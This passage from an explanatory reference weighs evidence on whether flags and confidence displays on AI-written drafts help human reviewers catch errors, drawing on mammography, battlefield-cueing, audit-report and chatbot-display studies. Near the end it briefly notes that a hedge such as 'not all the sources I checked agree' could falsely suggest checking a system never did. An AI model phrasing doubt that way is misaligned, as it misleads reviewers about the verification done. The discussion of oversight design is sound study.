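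Participants first took a short quiz on each topic. In the friction group, anyone who had outscored the model on a topic had to press a second button before seeing its answers on that topic. A message beside the button gave the model's average score and the participant's own estimated score, and asked whether they really wanted to see the answer. Of the 53 people in the group, 49 had this extra step in mathematics, 42 in foreign policy and 12 in computer science. Nobody had it in biology, where the model was right about 90 per cent of the time.

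People in the friction group asked for the model's answers significantly less often in all four topics, including biology. Collins and colleagues suggest that a message about the model's weakness in mathematics may have lowered people's opinion of it generally, or raised their confidence in themselves. At the end, the friction group guessed that the model would get 55 per cent of biology questions right, compared with 60 per cent in the other group. The friction group put their own score at 48 per cent, while the other group put theirs at 40 per cent. Both differences fit these explanations but are small enough to be due to chance.

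The friction group was more cautious in biology, consulting a mostly accurate model less often, but both groups got 67 per cent of the biology questions right.

This result may transfer to drafts better than the headline research in one respect, because every answer in the quiz came from the same model, as every sentence in an AI draft usually does. News stories come from many publishers, so a warning on one gives little reason to doubt the next. A reviewer who finds that a flagged survey doesn't exist has reason to doubt the rest of the briefing, which the same system wrote, and may start to check unflagged sentences. The Italian translators' extra edits outside the highlights could be an example of this.

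The quiz is a poor match in other respects. The message stated how often the model was wrong, which a flag on a single sentence doesn't do. People could also act on their distrust effortlessly, by not pressing a button. A reviewer who distrusts an unflagged paragraph has to do extra work to check it, and may approve it anyway if the deadline is close.

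## What happened when radiologists, soldiers and readers of audit reports were given similar prompts?

In all three fields, prompts drew people's attention to the marked items, and people often did worse on the rest. People searching a simulated battlefield missed more of the unexpected targets, and some radiologists missed more of the cancers that older software had failed to mark. Readers of company accounts paid less attention to the parts that the auditor hadn't singled out. Newer AI software has done better in breast screening. Radiologists using it in a large Swedish trial found more cancers with little more than half the usual number of readings, but the trial doesn't show how well they did on the cancers that the software failed to mark.

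### Arrows on a simulated battlefield

Helmet-mounted displays lay symbols over the wearer's view of the world. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, simulated one in a room with hilly terrain projected on its walls. They asked eight Army personnel and eight civilians to search the terrain for camouflaged objects. For some objects, an arrow on the display pointed towards them and changed into a frame when they came into view.

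Tanks always had an arrow, soldiers never did, and land mines had an arrow half the time. In one in ten trials, the researchers also hid a nuclear device close to a tank or a soldier. The device never had an arrow, but it stood out from the background more than the other objects did, and participants knew to report it before anything else.

The land mines are the fairest test of how the arrow affected the search for marked targets, because the same object appeared with and without an arrow. People found the mines much faster with an arrow, but found nearly all of them either way.

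The nuclear device was an important target, but it had no arrow. Participants found it 72 per cent of the time when it was near a soldier, who also had no arrow, and 53 per cent of the time when it was near a tank with an arrow. The difference was statistically significant, even with only 16 participants.

Two features of the design make the result harder to apply to drafts. Participants could report only one object in each trial, so anyone who reported the tank the arrow pointed to had no further chance to find the device. Participants also took longer to find soldiers, which gave them more time to come across the device while searching. A reviewer can go on reading after dealing with a flag, but one with a deadline may stop once the flags are done, as some programmers may have stopped when their code passed the tests.

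The other problem is that tanks and soldiers look different, so a tank might have distracted people from the device even without an arrow. Showing the device with mines would have settled the question, but the two never appeared together.

Yeh and Wickens then tested cues that were sometimes wrong, in *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001). Sixteen military personnel flew an unmanned aircraft and looked for camouflaged targets, with cues that were either always right or right 75 per cent of the time. Cues again helped people find the expected targets and drew attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were smaller when the cues were less reliable. In a doctoral dissertation, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000), Yeh also found that people noticed more of the unexpected targets near a cued object when the cues were partly reliable.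 The paper and the dissertation may draw on the same experiment, so they are not necessarily independent evidence.

If reviewers behave the same way, they'll make more use of better flags as they learn that the flags are usually right, but they'll also pay less attention to the unflagged text. Whether the draft improves then depends partly on how many errors are left in that text.

### Older software for reading breast X-rays

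Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks spots on a mammogram, or breast X-ray, that may be cancer. A radiologist examines the image and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. This resembles reviewing a draft with flagged passages because the software can mark harmless spots and miss dangerous ones, and the radiologist remains responsible for the whole image.

In 2001 Bin Zheng and colleagues published an experiment that varied the accuracy of the marks. Seven radiologists read the same 209 images five times, once without marks and four times with marks of different accuracy. The marks covered either 90 or 50 per cent of the real abnormalities, with an average of either 0.5 or 2 false marks per image. The radiologists did significantly better with the most accurate marks than with none. Their performance fell as the marks became less accurate, and they missed more of the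 abnormalities in unmarked areas.

This seems to conflict with the battlefield result, where less reliable cues drew less attention away from unmarked targets. The amount of work that bad cues create may explain the difference. Screening usually produces four images per woman, so two false marks per image would mean eight harmless spots to examine. Someone who follows one wrong arrow loses a few seconds and learns to look around. A draft with dozens of false flags would be more like the mammograms, and one with a few flags that are occasionally wrong would be more like the battlefield. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

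In a 2004 paper, Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues studied cancers that computer-aided detection (CAD) software had failed to mark correctly. Twenty professionals read 60 sets of mammograms with CAD, and another 19 read the same sets without it. Half of the sets contained cancer, and the researchers had chosen them so that the software was wrong about an unusually large share of the cancers.

Readers with CAD found fewer of the cancers overall, and the difference was largest where the software had failed. When the software had marked nothing on a mammogram that showed cancer, readers with CAD recalled the woman in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 46 per cent for readers without it. Annotated drafts need a similar test. However, the two groups had different readers, so they may have differed in skill. The software also failed far more often than it would in a clinic.

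Andrey Povyakalo, Alberdi and others avoided the first problem in 2013 by reanalysing an earlier trial in which the same 50 professionals had read 180 mammograms both with and without CAD. The original analysis had found no significant effect on average. The new one divided the readers by skill and the cancers by difficulty:

| Readers | Cancers | Change in share found with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| 44 less discriminating | 45 easier ones, most of which the software marked | Up 1.6 percentage points |
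| 6 most discriminating | 15 harder ones | Down 14.5 percentage points |

A small gain for most readers and a large loss for a few can therefore look like no effect. The researchers defined the groups after seeing the data, and the estimate of the loss is based on only six people and 15 cancers, so its exact size is uncertain. But the pattern matches the spell-checker experiment, in which stronger writers lost most on errors that the software hadn't marked.

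### CAD in ordinary clinics

An experiment can exaggerate both the benefits and the harms of a tool, because radiologists know they aren't working in a real clinic. Two large American studies looked at what happened in practice.

Joshua Fenton and colleagues compared 43 screening centres in 2007, seven of which had started to use CAD. In those seven, the share of cancers that radiologists caught rose from 80.4 to 84.0 per cent, a rise that could be due to chance. The share of healthy women whom they correctly cleared fell from 90.2 to 87.2 per cent, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* that the same study found 34 per cent more in situ cancers (ones that have not spread into surrounding tissue) but no increase in invasive ones. The in situ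 increase was not statistically significant either. Lång and colleagues conclude from this and other research that the benefits of conventional CAD could not justify its use in screening.

In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues reported on more than 600,000 digital mammograms. Radiologists caught 85.3 per cent of cancers with computer-aided detection (CAD) and 87.3 per cent without it, and cleared about the same share of healthy women either way. Among radiologists who had worked both ways, the odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with CAD as without. Clinics hadn't assigned mammograms to CAD at random, so differences in the images or working conditions might explain part of the gap.

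Neither study separated marked cancers from unmarked ones, so they can't show why CAD failed to help. Radiologists might have neglected unmarked areas, or they might have grown so used to false marks that they ignored correct ones too. Similarly, a flagging tool's encouraging test results may not carry over to daily work in an office. American clinics had used CAD for years before these results appeared.

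### AI in the Swedish screening programme

Newer software is trained on large collections of mammograms, and its marks are more accurate than those of older CAD. The best evidence on it comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in southwest Sweden, which randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard screening in 2021 and 2022.

In standard screening, two radiologists read every examination. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious spots. Radiologists were supposed to turn on these marks only after reading the images without them. The developers set the software to leave lower-scoring examinations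 unmarked so that needless marks would not disturb the reading or cause false alarms.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, report these results:

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
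| Recalls that turned out not to be cancer | 772 | 765 |

Radiologists using AI found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings and almost no extra false alarms. Most of the additional cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. This result is far better than older CAD achieved, and it shows that prompts can improve checking while reducing the work.

The trial tested several changes together, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the marks. The scores, the second reading for the riskiest examinations, and an instruction to recall the top 1 per cent unless they were obvious false alarms could all have contributed. Two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, found only 4 to 5 per cent more cancers with AI. In the Swedish study, radiologists saw the AI's findings only when a case went to a joint meeting. Hernström and colleagues suggest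 that MASAI may have done better because radiologists saw the findings while they read, although the software also differed.

### What the trial shows about unmarked examinations

The figures below, from Lång and colleagues, are broken down by risk score. They cover the half of the first 80,000 women in the trial who had AI-supported screening.

| Risk score | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
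|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7, no marks | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Radiologists found only six cancers in the examinations that could not have any marks. Either there were very few cancers to find, or radiologists looked less carefully when they saw a low score, or both.

The trial's designers expected a low score to make radiologists less suspicious and so reduce false alarms, and a high score to make them less likely to miss a cancer. Part of the aim was therefore for radiologists to pay less attention to low-scoring examinations. That is sensible if the scores are good enough, and it makes the number of missed cancers the most important result.

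Lång and colleagues concluded that the scores and marks did not seem to cause harmful automation bias, because the rate of false alarms did not rise. But that rate doesn't count a cancer that a radiologist misses because it has no mark. The researchers also warn that good results could eventually lead to overreliance.

A direct test would compare how often radiologists found low-scoring cancers with and without seeing the score, which requires scores for both groups. The researchers didn't run the software on the standard group's images during the trial, so they couldn't make this comparison. They planned to store the trial's mammograms so that later software could reanalyse them, which might make it possible.

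Radiologists often overruled the software. In the same group of women, it classed 490 examinations as extra high risk, and radiologists recalled 189 of them, of which 136 turned out to be cancer. Hernström and colleagues see the many dismissals as a sign of how important the radiologist's judgement is. But the radiologists' doubts about the marks, like those of the programmers who rejected many of an AI reviewer's comments, are weak evidence of how carefully they looked elsewhere.

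A tool can raise the total number of problems found while finding fewer of one kind. This may have happened with invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram. Radiologists found 31 of them with AI and 40 without. The difference could easily be chance, and Hernström and colleagues mention earlier research that does not support the idea that the software gives such cancers low scores.

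### Cancers that appeared later

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening has found nothing and before the next round, or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI support and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93 cases.

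The difference may be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening would not increase interval cancers by more than 20 per cent, and it succeeded. The researchers acknowledged in comments quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that the trial was not large enough to show an improvement.

These figures are the best evidence that AI prompts do not cause widespread neglect. If radiologists had missed many more cancers in unmarked examinations, more interval cancers should have appeared. Instead there were slightly fewer, even though most examinations had one reader instead of two. Radiologists could still have missed some additional cancers in unmarked examinations if the extra cancers they found in marked ones more than offset them.

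It's also unwise to judge a tool only by how many problems it finds. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the number of interval cancers fell by only 11. Because the trial assigned women at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Many of the 76 extra cancers might therefore have been found at a later screening anyway, or never have caused symptoms. Finding a cancer earlier can still help the patient a great deal, and Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers, the kind least likely to need treatment.

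An office could make a similar comparison for drafts by counting errors found after approval as well as corrections made before it. If flags double the corrections but just as many serious errors reach the public, most of the extra corrections were probably minor.

### Better software and wider use

Improving the software doesn't necessarily help it flag the cancers that people miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares a version of Transpara from the same generation as the trial's with a newer one. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 per cent. For interval cancers, which screening had missed, the figure barely changed, from 45.0 to 44.5 per cent.

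The software therefore got better at recognising cancers that radiologists were already catching. Part of the reason may be that many interval cancers can't be seen on the earlier mammogram. Lång and colleagues cite research in which only 20 to 30 per cent had shown highly suspicious signs there. A flagging system that learned from reviewers' past corrections could similarly improve its measured recall without reducing the number of errors that get through.

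Lund University said in its account of MASAI's final results that many Swedish regions had already begun to use AI-supported screening. MASAI was then the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. A 2026 position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, says that the MASAI results confirm a role for AI in reading mammograms. It also cites non-randomised studies in which detection rose by 17 and 18 per cent.

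The trial's success may also depend on who used the software. Sixteen radiologists at one Swedish unit did the readings. Most had more than five years' experience, and those with two years or less weren't allowed to read alone. Their counterparts in a drafting office would be specialists who check the same kind of document every day, but many people who approve AI drafts do so only occasionally, between other tasks.

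### Readers of company accounts

The audit report is the most similar in form to an annotated draft, because its prompts direct people through a long text. For financial years ending from December 2016 onwards, international standards have required auditors of listed companies to describe "key audit matters". These are the matters the auditor judged most significant in that year's audit, such as how the company valued a business it had bought. For each one, the auditor explains why it was significant and what the audit team did about it, and refers readers to the related part of the accounts.

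In 2018 Sirois, Bédard and Bera published an experiment that tracked people's eyes as they read a set of accounts. Only some participants received an audit report that described key audit matters. These participants went to the related notes sooner and paid relatively more attention to them. When the report described several matters, they paid less attention to the rest of the accounts.

This experiment is direct evidence that prompts in one part of a document can reduce attention elsewhere, which neither edit counts nor interviews with programmers could establish. It also suggests that the number of prompts matters. But the researchers measured attention, so the experiment can't show how many errors people would have found in either part. A reader who spends less time on a page doesn't necessarily miss an error on it.

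A key audit matter also means something different from a flag. The auditor has normally dealt with the problem before signing, so a key audit matter doesn't warn that a figure is wrong. The auditor's opinion also covers everything else in the accounts. Someone reading the accounts can reasonably give those other parts less attention because a professional has already examined them, whereas the reviewer of an AI draft is supposed to do that examination.

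Researchers later tested whether key audit matters change people's decisions, with mixed results. In an experiment published in 2020, Köhler, Ratzinger-Sakel and Theis found that professional investors' judgments of a company depended on the content of a key audit matter, but those of nonprofessional investors did not. Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson reported in 2023 that expanded audit reports in the UK had given investors little new information, largely because companies had already disclosed most of the risks. Neither study measured attention to the rest of the accounts, so they don't confirm or contradict the eye-tracking result. They suggest that drawing attention to a passage is not enough if readers lack the expertise to use it or already know the information in it.

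### Where drafts differ from scans

A radiologist reading a screening mammogram looks for one disease, and Transpara marks the two main forms it takes in an image, calcifications and soft-tissue lesions. An AI draft can contain a false figure, a citation to a book that doesn't exist, a licence clause without an appeal, or a conclusion that doesn't follow from the facts. Software that looks for one of these may be useless for the others. A low score on a mammogram means that the software searched the whole image for cancer and found little sign of it, whereas the absence of a flag on a paragraph may mean only that its citations exist.

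Errors are also far more common in drafts than cancers are in screening. Radiologists found about one cancer per 5,000 MASAI examinations that scored 1 to 7. In the AI-written biographies that Bouchard and colleagues tested, about one claim in ten was wrong even in the half that scored best. The comparison is rough, because the screening figure leaves out cancers that the radiologists missed. Even so, a radiologist can look quickly at a low-scoring mammogram with little risk, while a reviewer who skims the unflagged half of a draft could miss several errors.

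A radiologist can often judge a marked spot on a mammogram by looking at it, but a reviewer has to check the parcel figure in the drone briefing against a source elsewhere. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, makes a related distinction between perceptual tasks, where a system marks findings in images, and open-ended ones, where a doctor has to combine many kinds of information into a diagnosis. Among the perceptual tasks, it finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy. Checking a draft for a misspelt name is close to a perceptual task, but deciding whether a survey justifies a licensing rule is more open-ended.

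Radiologists also learn how their decisions turned out. Women they recall have further tests, and Swedish cancer registries record cancers that appear later. Hernström and colleagues suggest that this feedback may explain why the increase in detection grew from 20 per cent in the first analysis to 29 per cent in the full trial, as radiologists got used to the software and perhaps came to trust it more. A person who approves briefings may never find out that a figure was wrong, so they can't easily tell whether trusting the unflagged text was a mistake.

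## Does the form of the flag change what reviewers do?

The form of a flag can change how often people agree with AI text, how fast they decide and whether they look anything up, but these changes aren't always improvements. In the recent experiments that compared forms, no way of marking doubtful text made people significantly more accurate than they were with unmarked text. Some of the designs that people liked or trusted most were never tested on whether they helped anyone find an error.

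### Doubt shown for a word, a step or a whole answer

Villavicencio and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They gave eight hard yes-or-no medical questions to 192 people in the United States, none of whom had a medical job. Each came with an answer from GPT-4o mini, and four of the answers were wrong. Participants could open the links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

Four groups of 48 saw the same answers, but the model's uncertainty was shown differently to each. The first group saw no sign of it. The second saw a red bar with a single percentage for the whole answer. The third saw words shaded red, darker where the model had been less certain. The fourth saw a diagram of the answer's central claim and the arguments for and against it, with a percentage on each.

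| Display of doubt | Agreed with the AI | Opened a link | Searched the web | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 56% | 34% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 66% | No significant change | No significant change | 62% |
| Each step | 67% | 32% | 25% | 65% |
| Each word | 73% | No significant change | No significant change | 65% |

Shading words made people agree with the model significantly more often, although a warning is meant to do the opposite. By the paper's main estimates, agreement rose from 83 to 89 per cent when the model was right and from 52 to 57 per cent when it was wrong. Half the answers were wrong, so the two increases roughly cancelled out and accuracy hardly changed.

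Villavicencio and colleagues think the shading may reassure people about parts of an answer. When only a few words are red, people may take the rest as approved, as several programmers did with code that had no highlights. Some participants described the shading as an "attention guide" and others as "visual noise".

The percentage for the whole answer made people slightly less sure of their own answers (4.09 out of 5, compared with 4.25 for people who saw no display) but didn't significantly change what they did. People who saw the diagram were even less sure (3.96), yet they were also less likely to look for outside evidence.

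### Why a display of doubt might replace outside checking

Reading a diagram of claims, objections and percentages feels like checking, and because objections are already on the screen, there seems to be less need to look for others. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as "internal verification" instead of searching. In the diagram group, 12 people said they had verified nothing, compared with 5 in the group that saw a single percentage and 4 in the group that saw shaded words. One person in the diagram group explained that the tool seemed to summarise all the key information.

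The model wrote the claim, the objections and the percentages, so if it has learned a false fact about a drug, the diagram can look balanced and thorough even though every part of it depends on that fact.

A less worrying reading is that the diagram may mostly have cut unnecessary searches. People with the diagram searched the web for 16 per cent of the right answers and 34 per cent of the wrong ones, and the second figure matches the overall rate in the group with no display. But their better-aimed searches had no visible benefit, because they still agreed with 52 per cent of the wrong answers, the same as people without the diagram.

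It's also unclear which feature of the diagram mattered. It differed from the shading in its unit of text, its layout and the source of its scores. The model generated the diagram's percentages as part of its output, while the shading was based on token probabilities. So a plain percentage beside each sentence of a briefing might not have the same effect.

The difficulty of the questions may explain why no display improved accuracy. One participant reported searching the web carefully and being very confident in the final answers, but got half of them right. Checking outside sources should help more when the reviewer knows the subject and can find a clear answer, such as a parcel count in an official table.

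### What people think "confidence" means

Most displays of doubt are confidence scores, and people don't agree on what "confidence" means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight young users of AI chatbots and found that they used the word in several senses, sometimes in the same interview. The table shows each meaning applied to the parcel figure in the drone briefing.

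| What "85 per cent confident" might mean | What a reviewer might conclude |
|---|---|
| The statement has an 85 per cent chance of being right | About one such figure in seven is wrong, so it may be worth looking up |
| 85 per cent of the statement is accurate | Some detail is wrong, but perhaps not an important one |
| 85 per cent of the statement comes from the cited source | The rest may be the model's own addition |
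| The system has already checked the statement | Nobody needs to look it up |

The last meaning, that the answer has already been checked, is the dangerous one because it could lead reviewers to skip the check the label was supposed to prompt. One interviewee said she would take a very confident answer to mean "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Eight interviews are too few to show how common this reading is.

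Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong. The wrong drug answer, for example, gave a maximum daily dose about three times the correct one.

Some screenshots had no indicator. The others had a high- or low-confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree". The researchers attached high and low confidence to both right and wrong answers, so the indicators gave no information about accuracy.

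People still believed the arbitrary confidence labels to a small extent. They rated the accuracy of answers labelled high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5 and those labelled low-confidence at 3.62. The same groups rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong answers at 3.62, so the label shifted their ratings about as much as whether the answer was right.

The choice of format mattered little. The larger sample trusted percentages slightly less than plain labels and source icons, the least of any format, but ratings often didn't differ from those for a screenshot with no indicator. Most interviewees, however, had preferred percentages because they seemed exact. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the differences between formats disappeared. Trust fell furthest when a high-confidence answer turned out to be wrong.

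All of these results are ratings of a single static picture, with no links to open and no decision to make, so they can't show which format would lead a reviewer to check the source. A survey of 1,000 regular chatbot users by the same researchers gives limited evidence of how people check answers. Looking up more information online was one of the most common methods, and asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common.

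### Designs that people like and trust

Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025), in *Highlight All the Phrases*, ran two experiments on colour-coding, each with 104 IBM employees. Participants saw an AI answer beside a source they could assume was accurate. They saw the answer first unmarked, then with several kinds of marking that showed how well each part matched the source. Participants preferred the design that coloured every phrase on a scale from red for false to green for true.

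Colouring every phrase raised trust in the system from 2.63 to 3.31 out of 7 in the first experiment and from 2.75 to 3.67 in the second, although the answer stayed the same. In the first experiment, about half of that answer was false. More trust could still be reasonable, because a system that marks its own errors is more useful than one that doesn't. The few people who had first thought the answer accurate tended to trust the system less after seeing the colours.

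But the colours were far better than a real system could provide. The researchers assigned the scores by hand in the first experiment and calculated them in the second by comparing the answer with a correct version, which nobody has for a new briefing. Participants also rated how easy the answer was to check. With every phrase coloured, that rating rose significantly in the first experiment, from 4.29 to 4.74, but the rise in the second, from 4.81 to 5.03, could be due to chance. The researchers didn't measure how many errors people found.

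In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) measured people's judgements and asked whether a system should show doubtful facts at all. They gave 148 employees of one company short biographies written by ChatGPT, in which about 43 per cent of the facts were wrong. After reading each biography, participants judged whether one statement about the person was correct, and they could open a Wikipedia page to check.

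| Treatment of the biography | Trust (out of 5) | Right judgements | Opened the Wikipedia page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 3.22 | 78% | 58% |
| False facts highlighted in orange | 3.23 | 66% | 37% |
| True facts highlighted in blue | 3.31 | 78% | 60% |
| False facts removed | 3.87 | 86% | 59% |
| False facts made vague | 3.87 | 90% | 56% |

Removing the false facts or making them vague significantly raised trust above the other three designs. People in these two groups also judged significantly more statements correctly than people who saw orange highlights, but not significantly more than people who saw unmarked text.

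People who saw orange highlights did worst. This is puzzling because human annotators had already decided which facts were false, so someone who simply believed the highlights could have answered almost every question correctly. People in this group also opened the Wikipedia page least often, which would fit the idea that seeing doubt displayed can replace checking outside sources. However, neither gap between this group and the unmarked group was statistically significant, and each group had fewer than 30 people.

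Hiding doubtful facts looks good in this table because the researchers knew which facts were false and tidied the vague wording by hand. A real system would also remove true facts, leaving the reviewer nothing to check. Reviewers who trust the cleaner text more haven't necessarily checked it better. Vague wording is also risky in a briefing. If "about 38 per cent of parcels" became "many parcels", the sentence would be harder to disprove, but the council might still rely on it to license the drones.

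### Highlights that show supporting facts

Highlights can also help people follow an answer by connecting each statement to the fact behind it. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) prompted models to repeat a question with its key facts marked, then mark the same facts wherever the answer used them. Matching colours let a reader trace a number in the answer back to the question.

In one study, 63 students judged whether answers to arithmetic and reading problems were right, with at most two minutes for each. Half the answers were wrong. Students saw either highlighted answers or the same answers with the highlights removed.

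| | Highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right judgements when the answer was right | 84% | 79% |
| Right judgements when the answer was wrong | 55% | 72% |

Students with highlights decided about a quarter faster and accepted more answers of both kinds. Individual scores varied widely, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction is a concern for anyone whose job is to catch errors.

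Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are usually right more than half the time, and estimate that highlights would improve overall accuracy on realistic mixtures of answers. The rates in the table support this estimate. If 900 of 1,000 answers were right, people with highlights would make about 185 wrong judgements, compared with about 218 without. But they would accept about 45 of the 100 wrong answers, compared with about 28 without highlights, so the number of errors getting through would rise by more than half.

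That trade might suit a student checking homework, but it would suit a reviewer of regulations much less.

The highlights probably mislead because they show where a fact came from but not what the model did with it. In the physics screenshot that Warren and colleagues used, the model copied the force and the mass correctly from the question, then got the wrong answer by multiplying them when it should have divided. Highlights on both numbers would have been accurate. In the drone briefing, a highlight could correctly link "less than five kilometres" to a parcel survey and still make the inference about van traffic look sounder than it is.

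### Hedges and reasons

A system can also express doubt in a sentence instead of with colours or numbers, and the wording can change how well this works. Sunnie Kim and colleagues found in 2024 that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on a model when it was wrong, while "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective, according to Villavicencio and colleagues. Do and Geyer report that the first-person hedge also improved people's judgements.

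A hedge can also mislead readers about how much checking the system has done. One of the low-confidence answers that Warren and colleagues tested included the words "not all the sources I checked agree". A reader would reasonably infer that the system had checked several sources. If it hadn't, the hedge would itself be false, in addition to any errors in the answer.

Where the hedge appears also matters in a draft that others will read later. If the briefing says that "probably about 38 per cent" of parcels travel less than five kilometres, a councillor can't tell whether "probably" reflects an imprecise survey or doubt that the survey exists. The word may also remain in the approved version after someone has checked the figure. Putting the hedge in a margin comment avoids both problems, because the reviewer can delete it once the question is settled.

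Mei and colleagues designed U-Lens to give reviewers more information than a hedge, which doesn't identify what is wrong. It groups doubtful material into passages worth inspecting, ranks them, and adds context for judging each one, along with possible responses. In their experiment with 18 people, U-Lens helped people check more efficiently and direct their effort better than plain confidence cues did. People also found the work less demanding.

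This is the most encouraging result for flags that give reasons, but U-Lens also changed the grouping, the ranking and the suggested next steps, any of which could have produced the improvement. An experiment that added only a reason to the flag would show whether the reason itself helps.

### Choosing a form

The evidence leans towards marking a phrase or claim rather than a single term. In the first experiment by Do and colleagues, about 53 per cent of participants preferred marks on phrases and 27 per cent preferred marks on single terms. In the second, participants rated an answer with a number on every term as harder to check than an unmarked one (3.57 out of 7, compared with 4.81). Clutter may be the reason, since one answer in that experiment had 39 marked terms, compared with 10 in the first experiment. These results are opinions, but the higher agreement with word shading, which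 is a behavioural result, is also a reason for caution about marking single words. A reviewer can also look up a claim, whereas a shaded "38" leaves it unclear whether the number, the distance or the district is in doubt.

In Mei and colleagues' study, users who highlighted doubtful text hesitated over how much to include. On unfamiliar subjects, they often doubted the whole passage but couldn't pick out a specific point. A system may need to let one flag cover a whole paragraph when the doubt is about how the paragraph's claims fit together.

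**Number of levels.** A full colour scale was popular, but participants did not rate it as significantly easier to use than marks on low-scoring phrases alone. People interpret percentages in conflicting ways, and most systems' scores rank claims better than they estimate probabilities. Two levels, such as "check first" and "check if there is time", would show only the ranking. None of these experiments compared these two levels with a percentage on a real draft.

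Marking high-confidence text offers little benefit and carries some risk. Blue highlights on true facts did not change judgements, and adding green highlights to red ones made little difference in the car experiment. Arbitrary high-confidence labels made answers look more accurate, and highlights on supporting facts led students to accept more wrong answers. If an office wants to mark text that needs less attention, it would be safer to record a completed check, such as "source opened, figure matches on page 12", than the model's supposed confidence.

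A flag on the noise survey could give a confidence level, such as "30 per cent confident", or a reason, such as "a search of the noise office's website found no survey from 2024". The reason gives the reviewer a next step. But reviewers can also rely on a reason instead of checking, as they may have done with the diagram of arguments. The safest reason is probably short and directs the reviewer to a document, register or person outside the system. A long explanation of the model's uncertainty gives the reviewer more of the model's writing to assess.

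## How accurate and complete must flags be to reduce the errors that get through?

Flags reduce the errors that get through when they help reviewers catch more extra errors in flagged passages than they cause reviewers to miss elsewhere. No single level of accuracy guarantees this, because the result depends on how well reviewers use the flags, how much less carefully they read unflagged passages, and how much time false alarms take.

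### A break-even model

A simple model shows how these factors together affect the number of errors that get through. The model is this reference's own illustration, not a published result, and its example values are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| r | Flag recall | Varies |
| d0 | Detection rate in a draft without flags | 50% |
| d1 | Detection rate on flagged errors | 80% |
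| d2 | Detection rate on unflagged errors in a draft with flags | 30% |

With flags, a reviewer finds a share d1 of the flagged errors and a share d2 of the others. Flags help if the total is higher than d0:

> r × d1 + (1 − r) × d2 > d0

Moving the terms around gives r × (d1 − d2) > d0 − d2. As long as reviewers find flagged errors more often than unflagged ones, dividing both sides by d1 − d2 gives the break-even point:

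> r > (d0 − d2) ÷ (d1 − d2)

In the example, break-even recall is (0.5 − 0.3) ÷ (0.8 − 0.3), or 0.4. Suppose the drone briefing contains 10 errors. The fractions below are averages over many such briefings.

| Flag recall | Flagged errors found | Unflagged errors found | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | – | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 30% | 2.4 | 2.1 | 5.5 |
| 40% | 3.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| 60% | 4.8 | 1.2 | 4.0 |

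Break-even recall depends heavily on d2. If reviewers read unflagged text as carefully as they would without flags, d2 stays at 50 per cent and even a few correct flags help. If d2 drops to 40 per cent, break-even recall is 25 per cent, and if d2 drops to 10 per cent, it is about 57 per cent.

An office that doesn't know d2 can assume the worst case, that reviewers find no errors in unflagged text. Break-even recall is then d0 ÷ d1, or 62.5 per cent in the example. A tool with higher recall would reduce the number of missed errors even if reviewers ignored unflagged text.

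The same flags can help one reviewer and harm another. A strong reviewer might find 70 per cent of errors without flags and, with them, 80 per cent of flagged errors and 30 per cent of unflagged ones. The tool would need 80 per cent recall, meaning it flags 80 per cent of all errors, for that reviewer to break even. A weaker reviewer might find 30 per cent of errors without flags and, with them, 70 per cent of flagged errors and 20 per cent of unflagged ones, and would break even at 20 per cent recall. A tool with 60 per cent recall would therefore help the weaker reviewer and harm the stronger one. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, found a similar pattern among people reading mammograms.

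### When unflagged errors are more serious

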